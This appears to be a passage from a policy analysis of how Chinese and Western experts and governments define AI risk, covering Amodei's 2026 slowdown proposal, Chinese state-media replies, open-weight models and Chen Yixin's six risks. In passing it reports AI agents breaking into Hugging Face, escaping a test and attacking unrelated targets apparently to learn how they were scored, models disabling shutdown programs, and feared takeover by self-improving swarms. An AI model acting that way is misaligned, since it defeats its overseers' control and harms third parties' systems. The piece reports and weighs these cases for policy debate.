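Dong Ting was puzzled that experts keep agreeing about AI risks at conferences, but their countries then go back to competing. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) concludes that defining AI risk has become "a new arena for international competition".

She begins with a contrast. A nuclear weapon has a known blast, radiation and fallout, and climate change has measurable indicators, but AI is "a blank canvas". Nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger is mass unemployment, discrimination by algorithms or a takeover by superintelligence. Each participant can therefore promote the definition that suits it:

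- **The United States** stresses existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.
- **Europe** stresses ethics and trustworthiness, which extends its experience of regulating data.
- **AI companies** stress the safety methods they are good at and choose benchmarks that favour them.

Dong thinks this has reversed the normal order of work, so that people choose a story about risk first and then look for technical threats that fit it. Whoever gets others to accept a definition as "scientific consensus" gains power over markets and the direction of the technology.

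She doesn't conclude that the dangers are imaginary. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality", she writes, and she considers technical research, contingency plans and safeguards essential however people define the risk. She also wants cooperation, but through several competing systems of governance that learn from each other, because she thinks a single global framework is neither achievable nor necessary.

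The thesis explains some of what her colleagues do. Xiao's definition of misuse, for example, excludes governments, so neither government has to answer for it. Chinese officials also seem to act on the thesis. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing believes that letting "Washington and Berkeley" define safety would give up a competitive edge.

Dong's own comparisons, though, weaken the thesis as an explanation for failed cooperation. Everyone could measure a nuclear blast, and the superpowers still built tens of thousands of warheads. Governments have good climate data and still argue about who should cut emissions. Countries can agree completely about a danger and compete anyway, because each would like the others to be the ones who hold back. Disputed definitions make this worse, but they can't be the main cause.

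National interest is also a weaker predictor of how people define AI risk than Dong suggests. Trump has dismissed the existential warnings that she attributes to the United States, and Zeng Yi wants a slowdown that might preserve the American lead. People still have to judge which danger is greatest, but they have better evidence about which dangers exist than they did when Dong wrote. Researchers have since measured how much AI helps novices in a biology laboratory, and the evaluation group METR has investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

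To her credit, Dong includes China in the analysis, listing its slogan that AI safety is "a global public good" among the competing narratives. She says the slogan challenges Western dominance, though she describes it more kindly than the others. Economists use "public good" for something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Some safety work fits this definition well. A published method for catching deceptive models can help every laboratory, and preventing a pandemic protects every country.

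The slogan is also convenient for Beijing. A country that is behind usually gains more from sharing than the leader does, and a call to share safety research can easily become a call to share technology. But chips are not a public good, since a seller can withhold them and two buyers can't use the same one at once. The slogan therefore supports a Chinese request for American safety research much better than a request for American chips. It also implies that China should publish its own AI failures.

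### The slowdown dispute of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, a year after Dong's article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a proposal that defined the danger and suggested a remedy. Chinese state media treated both as a strategic move.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, which alarmed him because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak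 for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but he now believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the dangers.

His plan has three steps, which could overlap:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
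3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The New Indian Express says the third step has four levels for China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei calls an agreement to pause "unlikely".

Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over China "as large as possible". He would withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guard models against theft and stop unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Beijing responds to such accusations by saying that distillation is common in the industry.

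*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. He argues that projects associated with the Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. The first reason fits poorly with the rest of Amodei's essay, where the main example of failed alignment is American and he admits to less severe incidents at Anthropic.

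The restrictions on China are central to the plan because the size of the American lead limits how much time American companies can lose before an unrestrained Chinese rival overtakes them. If they are eight months ahead, they can lose up to eight months. Amodei wants a year or two, so he needs a lead of about that size. In The Decoder's summary of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, tighter controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also wants to avoid a "destabilizing" neck-and-neck race, presumably because a company that is barely ahead has the most reason to cut corners.

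### The Chinese replies

The next day, a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026) reports that the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate afterwards. The editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

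On 14 September a *China Daily* editorial described Anthropic's call to slow AI development, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed, as a "coordinated play". It compared the companies to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, and said the proposal was meant to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial at length.

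The same day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) treats the remark as a reply to Amodei's warnings about China. But Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) never mentions the proposed restrictions on China, so its readers would think the ministry was rejecting a slowdown or fear of AI in general. The first reading fits better with Xi's call two months earlier for measures against loss of control.

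### Unequal terms

Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out a contradiction in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*. Amodei admits that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation, but he also wants to slow China down and widen the American lead. The proposal's third step can't work without Chinese consent, and Beijing has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it in second place.

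A large American lead might even provoke China. Bauschard says it could look to Beijing like "a closing window" and cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. This resembles the "use it or lose it" problem that Qi Haotian describes for nuclear weapons.

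Amodei's plan corresponds to the case in the KU Leuven model where the leading country pauses and the other sprints. The sprint ends when the trailing country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs about chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence about the part that might change Chinese minds, sharing incident data with Beijing.

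His wording may also hurt cooperation. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The study didn't test political leaders, but it supports Xiao's claim that hostile language makes cooperation harder.

Amodei could reply that a lead gives the US bargaining power, and that China would be more willing to accept limits if it had no chance of winning. He would still have to say how large the lead must be. When Qian asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls before any slowdown, nobody had a clear answer. The implicit one seemed to be "the larger, the better", and on those terms a slowdown might never start.

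*China Daily* was less fair when it complained about a global framework that excludes China. Amodei leaves China out of the second step but includes it in the third, and he says outright that global pacing will require its cooperation.

### Suspect motives

Xiao joined in, telling Global Times that Chinese open-source models challenge Anthropic on cost and performance and that Amodei wants restrictions to protect his company's competitive advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said AI companies gain from making AI seem powerful and dangerous because governments then treat the companies as strategic infrastructure, which raises their valuations and the barriers to new competitors.

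Some Americans are equally suspicious. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the race it wants to slow. He fully agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting Amodei, or the industry, set the pace.

Karpf is right to separate these questions. Amodei's financial interest is a good reason not to let him write the rules, and to discount claims that rest on his judgement alone, such as the forecast of six to 12 months. It has no bearing on whether AI has begun to improve itself or whether agents escaped from a test. China's regulators, who own no shares in Anthropic, made both points that same month in the latest version of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

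The word "coordinated" also exaggerates how united the Americans were. Altman and Musk run rival companies, and Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk argues that Chinese analysts often look for a well-organised plot against China and miss how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. At a conference in Seoul, a ChinaTalk writer told a Chinese attendee that Amodei thinks democracies should dominate AI because it could greatly increase national power. The man was baffled and asked, "It's this straightforward? Then … nothing else?"

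The *China Daily* editorial ended more constructively than it began. It called for the two countries to cooperate where neither "can manage the consequences alone", which is one of Xiao's conditions for a shared risk, and welcomed the planned official dialogue. Amodei returned to the subject in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists all five.

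### Are open models safer?

A commercial and technical dispute about open-weight models underlies the quarrel over motives. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models secret, while many Chinese companies publish theirs. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* repeats a *Global Times* figure of more than 10 billion downloads for Chinese open models. It also reports that Xi proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

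Fu had already argued in Paris that openness is good for safety. She accepted that open models carry risks, but said outsiders find their vulnerabilities sooner, so developers can improve the models promptly. She worried more about the opacity of some large companies' models. Zhao reported in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* that Fu used DeepSeek's models as an example. Yoshua Bengio, on the same panel, agreed that openness makes problems easier to identify but feared that bad actors would misuse the models.

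Fu and Bengio can both be right because they have different users in mind. Openness does more to prevent accidents among honest users than to prevent misuse. Fu's argument works for ordinary open-source software, where someone finds a flaw, someone else publishes a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. A hospital running an open model would also install the fix, but a criminal who has downloaded one to help with cyberattacks has no reason to switch to a safer version. Inspection also reveals less than it does with ordinary software, because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

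China's own AI Safety Governance Framework supports Bengio on misuse, warning that open models help it spread. Fu's article mentions the risks only in general terms.

Stronger models will make Beijing's position harder to hold. Chen fears the damage Mythos could do to infrastructure. A Chinese open-weight model with the same abilities would give China its own tool, but it would also give one to every criminal group, and Chinese infrastructure would be among the targets. Openness could still be worthwhile if it helped defenders more than attackers. The Hugging Face case shows that it can help defenders, but a single case can't show whether it helps them more than attackers.

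Developers could keep much of the benefit Fu describes by letting outside experts test a powerful model before publishing its weights, and withholding the weights if the tests went badly. Someone would then have to decide which experts get access. Anthropic made a similar choice when it offered Mythos to selected organisations for defensive work, and Chen's complaint about closed American systems is partly about who makes such choices.

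## How do their accounts of AI danger differ from Western ones?

Americans disagreed with one another, as well as with China, about slowing down AI. Amodei wanted to limit its pace. Before his September 2026 talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). A comparison of Chinese and "Western" views of AI danger therefore has to separate at least three Western groups: American AI laboratories and safety researchers, the US government, and European regulators.

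The laboratories and researchers worry most about the AI itself. In an interview for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that AGI has always been the "anchor" for American thinking, so each new accident or mathematical breakthrough makes people ask whether AGI is close. He said that China's leaders look at new evidence "without the conclusion in mind".

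The US government worries more about who has the AI. Xiao notes that an executive order and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 treat AI safety as a matter of national security and emphasize cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and malicious use. According to Sheehan, Treasury Secretary Bessent goes further and thinks a China with superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this and says nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept.

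European regulators approach AI as a product. The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and companies must show that a high-risk system meets the rules before they sell it. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) interpret this as treating AI much like a medical device or a machine.

| | Chinese strategists | American laboratories and safety researchers | US government | European regulators |
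|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the harm? | Criminals, malfunctions and US-China rivalry | AI that people can't control, and misuse | Rival states, terrorists and criminals with AI | Products that endanger health or rights |
| How soon? | Misuse now, no date for loss of control | Possibly within months or a few years | Now for cyberattacks | As soon as a product is on sale |
| By what path? | An accident or attack that a rival misreads | AI that improves faster than people can test it | An enemy gets better AI or attacks infrastructure | An unsafe system reaches the market |
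| What remedy? | Dialogue, crisis channels and shared technical work | Testing, and for some a slowdown | Stay ahead, and test models with companies | Certify high-risk systems before sale |
| Who decides? | Governments, with advice from experts | Companies and outside evaluators, then governments | The president and security agencies, with companies | Lawmakers, regulators and certifying bodies |

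Zeng Yi is not in the Chinese column because most of his warnings would belong in the next column. The strategists and the US government fear similar kinds of criminals, but the US government also sees Chinese AI as a danger, just as China's state security minister sees American AI as one. Like the Europeans, the strategists prefer public rules, but they write about relations between states and seldom about individual rights. They disagree most with the American laboratories, over how soon AI might escape human control and whether to slow its development.

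### Agreement on what could go wrong

Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared Chinese and American public statements about the most extreme dangers in an early study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, and found more agreement than many Americans expected. For China, they searched first for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then for related terms they came across, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They prioritized officials, senior academics and people likely to advise policymakers. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and on testimony to government bodies.

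Experts in China and the United States have warned about AGI, AI that escapes human control, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua, compared AI to nuclear technology and said it might have been best never to discover uranium. In one of its standards, TC260 told companies to be cautious with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. U.S. Representative Beyer said that Congress couldn't ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction.

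The same TC260 standard also called for companies to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Its main content risks included inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Wasil and Durgin found nothing comparable in the American statements. They also noted that China had no AI safety institute, which was true until the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared eight months later.

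Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their method could show that such fears existed in China and the United States, but not how common they were. If half of American experts and one in 20 Chinese experts had held these views, the same search would have turned up striking quotations from both. They call their approach subjective and say they did not try to describe debates about how likely the dangers were. Most of their Chinese examples come from scientists and technical standards, not from people who write about foreign policy.

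Brian Tse of Concordia AI made a similar judgement in September 2026, but paid more attention to the differences. CNA quotes him as saying that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". Those differences matter in practice because two officials with the same list of ten dangers will fund different research if one ranks loss of control first and the other ranks it eighth. The government think tank CAICT gave loss of control medium-low priority in late 2025, when Amodei's company was building much of its public identity around that risk.

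Americans who organise talks seem to expect this difference in ranking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* foresees official cooperation that starts with risks both sides already recognise (cyberattack and biological misuse) and only "potentially" reaches loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that three American researchers travelled to China in spring 2026 and made "the American case" on loss of control. The phrase suggests that the researchers thought they needed to persuade people.

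### What each government means by "safety"

Experts can agree about dangers while their governments use the word "safety" for different things. Guo and Zhang tested this by measuring which words appear together in official documents from the EU, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and scored every pair of terms:

score = ln[P(both) ÷ (P(first) × P(second))] ÷ −ln P(both)

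P is the share of windows that contain the word or words. The score is 0 if two words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always appear together.

The word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" in the European documents (0.52) and "robustness" in the American ones (0.38), while in the Chinese documents *anquan* was most closely tied to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name. The EU certifies a product, the United States wants a system that performs reliably, and China manages infrastructure that mustn't disturb social order. They think this explains failed coordination better than rivalry does, because governments can't align rules for things that aren't the same.

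These numbers only weakly support that conclusion. In the American documents, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, about as many as a single use of the word would produce, and the same is true of "reliability", which came second. The European result rests on far more text, but the AI Act repeatedly names health, safety and fundamental rights together, and that stock phrase would create much of the link. In the Chinese documents, "stability" scored only slightly higher than "evaluation" (0.23), a word that would fit in an American safety policy. The American texts also include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

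The Chinese result fits the broad official meaning of *anquan*, which includes political security. But technical people can run similar tests even when their vocabularies differ. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations show "closer convergence" with American and British ones. The same paper describes a study by Siddiqui and colleagues of more than 40 policy documents in their original languages. The study found that American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them under their safety frameworks, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not yet adopted it systematically. Differences of that kind can shrink quickly if a regulator or a few companies copy the practice.

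### How soon, and through software or machines?

Chinese and Western accounts differ on timing. Amodei warns about the next six to 12 months. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself but believe "takeoff" is still a long way off. He thinks policymakers in Beijing share that view, so they focus on supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy, and see no crisis that would justify slowing down.

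A few interviews with AI researchers suggest the same thing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants who knew the Chinese research community said that scepticism about an intelligence explosion was widespread there. One described Chinese companies as "very application oriented" and keen to make some money. But several participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, and one PhD student contrasted it with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". If that is right, the unusual group is a few thousand people in California, and "Chinese versus Western" is the wrong description of the gap.

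Researchers in the two countries also picture different routes to AGI. Zilan Qian, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion driven purely by software. She points out that each vision suits its country's resources, since China is strong in manufacturing but short of chips, and the United States has plenty of chips but a weaker robotics industry.

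People would get more warning if AI advanced through robots than through programs that improve their own code. Companies have to build robots, ship them and learn from their failures, which takes time and happens where others can see it. A self-improving program could make much of its progress inside one data centre. Someone who expects the slower route through robotics therefore has good reason to think ordinary regulation can keep up.

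Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot say that AGI is their goal. In July 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai told employees that the company would spend two years on the "Touch High Project", an effort to build AI that can improve itself, according to Mint (2026). Chorzempa thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to the hard safety problems, a plan that works only if the Americans find those solutions and publish them.

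### Lu Chuanying on two paths to AGI

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives the strategists' own version of this contrast in Xiao and colleagues' collection. He starts with a disagreement among technologists, some of whom think AGI requires a better understanding of intelligence, while others expect to reach it by adding data and computing power to today's models. Lu thinks both groups neglect the state. He argues that nobody knows which technique will work, when, or what it will do to society, and that markets left to themselves may commit too early to one technique and can't deal with the social and political consequences.

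Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path". The government sets strategy, pays for basic research and regulates safety, while a handful of large companies concentrate resources on improving their models. This brings quick breakthroughs and lets the leader set global standards in practice. But the country may become locked into one technique, with little room to change course if progress stalls. He adds that concentrating so much data and computing power makes ethical and security problems worse.

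Lu says China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure path". Its strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI. The state builds computing networks, opens up industries where companies can apply AI, and coordinates government departments so that AI spreads through the whole economy. Lu considers this path more stable and controllable, but coordination costs rise and breakthroughs can't be scheduled.

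Lu insists that neither path is simply better, but he assigns them very different kinds of risk. The American risks include harm to other people, while the Chinese ones are expense and delay. He doesn't mention an obvious danger of China's path. A fault that is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot could stop factories, hospitals and government offices all at once if they ran on the same model. Infrastructure is also hard to switch off, which is a problem for any plan to stop runaway AI with an emergency shutdown.

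Lu's contrast also describes governments better than companies. Tang's project focuses almost entirely on the model, and American companies are selling AI across industries. Lu's essay is most useful for explaining why the two governments worry about different failures. Officials can concentrate on laboratories if AGI comes from a breakthrough in one model, but if it builds up across an economy, they have to watch the whole economy, and no single moment looks like the right one for a pause.

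### Who gets to check the AI

American laboratories and the Chinese state both accept outside testing, but they differ on who should do it. Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies with the kind of access employees have. CNA notes that China has not proposed embedding independent monitors in companies. China instead relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

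Xiao says both systems have an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialist groups hold most knowledge of frontier AI, but only governments can make policy or manage a national crisis. She wants stronger government capacity and regular channels between officials and technical experts. Amodei's first step needs no new authority, because a company can invite evaluators in.

Neither arrangement makes the evaluators fully independent. According to ChinaTalk, Zhou Bowen runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops its own models, and also chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards. He therefore helps write rules for organisations like his own. In the American case, the company chooses which evaluators to invite, but they can complain in public or find other funding, which is much harder for a state body.

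### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

People in China and the West soon cited the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents as an example of AI danger, but they drew different lessons from it because they framed it differently.

METR, the American evaluation group, investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. In this account, the danger lies in the agents and the way companies train and contain them, and the people who most need to act are at OpenAI and its competitors.

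Xiao concludes from the incident that AI agents are becoming more capable and that international cooperation is important. Her example of cooperation is an open Chinese model from Z.ai that helped contain the agents. She then argues for government talks because AI risks and risk management both cross borders, and she says officials in Washington and Beijing are the ones who need to act.

Both accounts fit the basic facts, but Xiao's evidence is weaker than she suggests. CNA reports that Hugging Face used the model to analyse the intrusion, which is a smaller role than containing it. The company also didn't need help from anyone in China, because it could download the model and run it. The episode is a good argument for open-weight models but a much weaker one for cooperation between governments, which had no part in this use of the model.

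A case from September 2026 would have supported Xiao's argument better. Calif, a small California company, used AI tools to create a demonstration attack on WeChat, the Chinese app that more than a billion people use for messages and payments. Thorbecke describes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* how Calif told WeChat's owner, Tencent, which quickly fixed the problem. People in two countries did have to trust each other with dangerous information, but they worked for private companies, and Chan describes the same demonstration as alarming to China.

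Xiao's account also differs from the standard Chinese one. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get round test environments and attack real systems, according to CNA. Wang, like METR, is concerned with how the AI itself behaves. Xiao wrote in English just before official talks, and her purpose probably explains her emphasis better than her nationality does.

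### Does distance from the frontier explain the difference?

Chan attributes the gap over timing to Chinese companies having less computing power and making slower progress, which makes takeoff look remote to them. Some engineers at top Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a report that Mint republished, that an existential threat still seemed distant and that they trailed American laboratories by months or more. In the same report, Qian suggested that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things".

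If Chan is right, concern should grow as Chinese models improve, and to some extent it has. Z.ai said in August 2026 that it had matched Mythos's ability to find security flaws. Tang has promised "extreme safety governance" alongside self-improvement, including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously, especially cyberattacks and runaway AI.

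But a gap of months is too small to explain such different forecasts. If a dangerous model appeared in California in 12 months and Chinese laboratories were eight months behind, the Chinese equivalent would arrive in 20 months, which is still soon. Chinese researchers must also expect slower progress or disagree with Amodei about the 12 months.

If an American AI escaped and spread across the internet, it could reach computers in Shanghai the same day. A Chinese official who thinks American laboratories are close to takeoff therefore has reason to worry, even if every Chinese laboratory is years behind.

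### Confidence in state control

Another explanation is that Chinese officials find it hard to imagine anything overpowering the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a *New York Times* report, describes a simple response to rogue AI, which is to unplug it, shut down the internet and detain whoever is responsible. In Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of the same report, one interviewee points out that the authorities can cut off a city's electricity or take away people's phones. She asks how anyone could persuade the Party that something inside a computer is a threat.

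The Chinese public seems confident too. A survey by the consultancy Edelman found that 86 percent of people in China trust their government, compared with 39 percent in the United States, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Proč se Čína, na rozdíl od USA, nebojí katastrofických scénářů*. The comparison needs some caution, because people in a one-party state may hesitate to tell a pollster that they distrust the government.

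This explanation fits the remedies well. Officials who trust the state's reach will naturally describe controlling AI through inspections, early warning and emergency stops. It fits the dangers less well, since the government's own AI safety framework describes models that disabled a shutdown program. Chinese police also can't unplug a data centre in Texas or erase a model that people have downloaded abroad. Even at home, a blackout would do more harm as more hospitals and factories came to depend on AI, so Lu's infrastructure path would slowly make it harder to pull the plug.

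### Culture and public optimism

Liang Fang, who leads AI safety work at Concordia AI, offers a cultural explanation, according to Minval Politika's summary. She says Chinese culture stresses the unity of heaven and humanity, so people see technology more as a companion than as a destructive force, and the Frankenstein story, in which a creation turns on its maker, seems foreign. Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute has made a similar argument based on Daoist and Buddhist ideas about living alongside more powerful beings. Big Think objects that early followers of the schools she cites often criticized machines.

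Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, applies the cultural argument to Americans. He told Thompson that the people building AI in the West grew up on science fiction about life after AGI and believe they are building that future. But Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that Chinese researchers have read the science fiction too, and that many follow the same online debates.

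Polls show that Chinese respondents are much more optimistic about AI than Americans. More than 85 percent consider it more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans, according to figures cited in Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*. Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities for *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. However, these questions don't measure fear of catastrophe, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it has a 5 percent chance of ending in disaster.

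Qian traces the optimism to recent history, not ancient philosophy. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and she argues that people learned to treat enthusiasm as the only permissible response to upheaval. Censorship may also hide some of the fear. Lawfare argues that it would be hard for open hostility to AI to emerge where the authorities break up even costumed mockery of their policies, although people can discuss job losses and scams. The mood is also changing, and in July 2026 Semafor described a collective bout of anxiety over AI in China, where people had greeted earlier technologies with enthusiasm. Culture is the weakest of these explanations, because a tradition thousands of years old can't explain a change that took a few years.

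### Money for independent safety work

ChinaTalk attributes the difference to money. A young American who worries about AI can join a small non-profit and make a well-paid career of it. In China, the only established paths are underfunded doctoral programmes and a handful of posts, so worrying about AI is "more of a hobby".

China's 2016 Charity Law puts charitable work under the Party's leadership and in practice steers donations towards approved causes such as health and education. Another law from the same year requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. Over the following years, many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting that share at home.

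Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors spend between $250 million and $600 million a year on AI safety. China has 539 billionaires, and one or two of them could pay for a sizeable safety movement, but none has done so. The safety association launched in Paris is a network of people who work at Tsinghua, CAICT and elsewhere, not a new organisation with its own staff and budget.

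Funding explains how much safety work gets done and how independent it is better than it explains what people believe. Zeng Yi reached his alarming conclusions inside a state academy, and American donors paid for safety research because some of them already feared AI. But the lack of funding in China helps explain who speaks for the country in English. Professors of international relations have salaries, travel budgets and a recognised reason to meet Americans. A Chinese researcher who wanted to spend five years on an unpopular theory of how AI might escape control would struggle to find an employer.

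## Do Chinese-language texts and official conduct match what they tell foreigners?

The strategists choose their subjects with American readers in mind, so their essays need checking against what Chinese officials say and Party journals publish at home. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI but did not include loss of control. But two months later, the Party's theory journal published an essay warning that AI could threaten human survival.

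### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration of China manages, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). In David Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen opens by calling AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry between major powers. Xiao Qian, however, tells Americans that talking about AI this way creates danger.

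JRJ, a Chinese financial website, reprinted the six risks. The strategists mention most of them in English, but several change meaning on the way:

| Chen's risk | In the English essays? | What changes for foreign readers |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | In part | A threat to Party rule becomes disinformation that harms both countries |
| Cyberattack | Yes | The attackers are mainly criminals, not hostile states |
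| Leaks of secrets | Barely | Espionage becomes data protection |
| Foreign monopoly | Yes | Very little |
| Social governance | Yes | Unemployment joins the list |
| Warfare | Yes | A contest to win becomes a danger to avoid together |

Chen puts political security first. He notes that more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. He fears that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, spread harmful information and turn people against each other. He says this directly threatens China's political system and official ideology.

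Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the *New York Times* the example of a fake video of Xi Jinping making an announcement, which could spread quickly and cause chaos. Infobae carries the report in Spanish as *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Dong Ting also worries about fakes that spread faster than the facts. But she is concerned with false material, and "harmful information" can be true. An accurate AI-written account of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would not be disinformation in Dong's sense, though Chen's ministry could easily consider it harmful.

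China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) had already expressed this concern in diplomatic language. The Chinese text opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, "social systems" and social order. China's social system includes one-party rule, which many foreign diplomats could overlook when supporting that sentence.

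Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the *New York Times* that Chen had drawn a red line before the September talks with Washington, and that Beijing would never trade political security for an international safety agreement. Chen doesn't say so himself, but Gao is probably right. The red line may matter little in practice, because the strategists' proposals on biological misuse and military accidents don't require China to relax its censorship.

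**Cyberattack** appears in both sets of texts, but with different culprits. For Xiao, they are mainly criminals and terrorists. Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and says that "some countries" as well as organisations can now find software flaws in bulk and automatically link them into complex attacks. How a government responds to a flaw in a power grid depends on who might exploit it. Two governments can share information about a criminal gang, but a government that fears the other will want to strengthen its own defences first. Chan reads Chen's article as a call for China to move faster and use AI to repair its vulnerabilities.

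**Leaks of secrets** hardly come up in the English essays. Chen writes that foreign spy agencies use AI to collect state data, business secrets and personal information. He also blames careless Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products. He warns that outsiders could take control of a user's device through the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, nicknamed "lobster" in Chinese. Infobae reports that, a week before Chen's article, Anthropic said China's Moonshot had been redirecting its users' queries to Claude. Some of the material came from video surveillance linked to the Chinese military.

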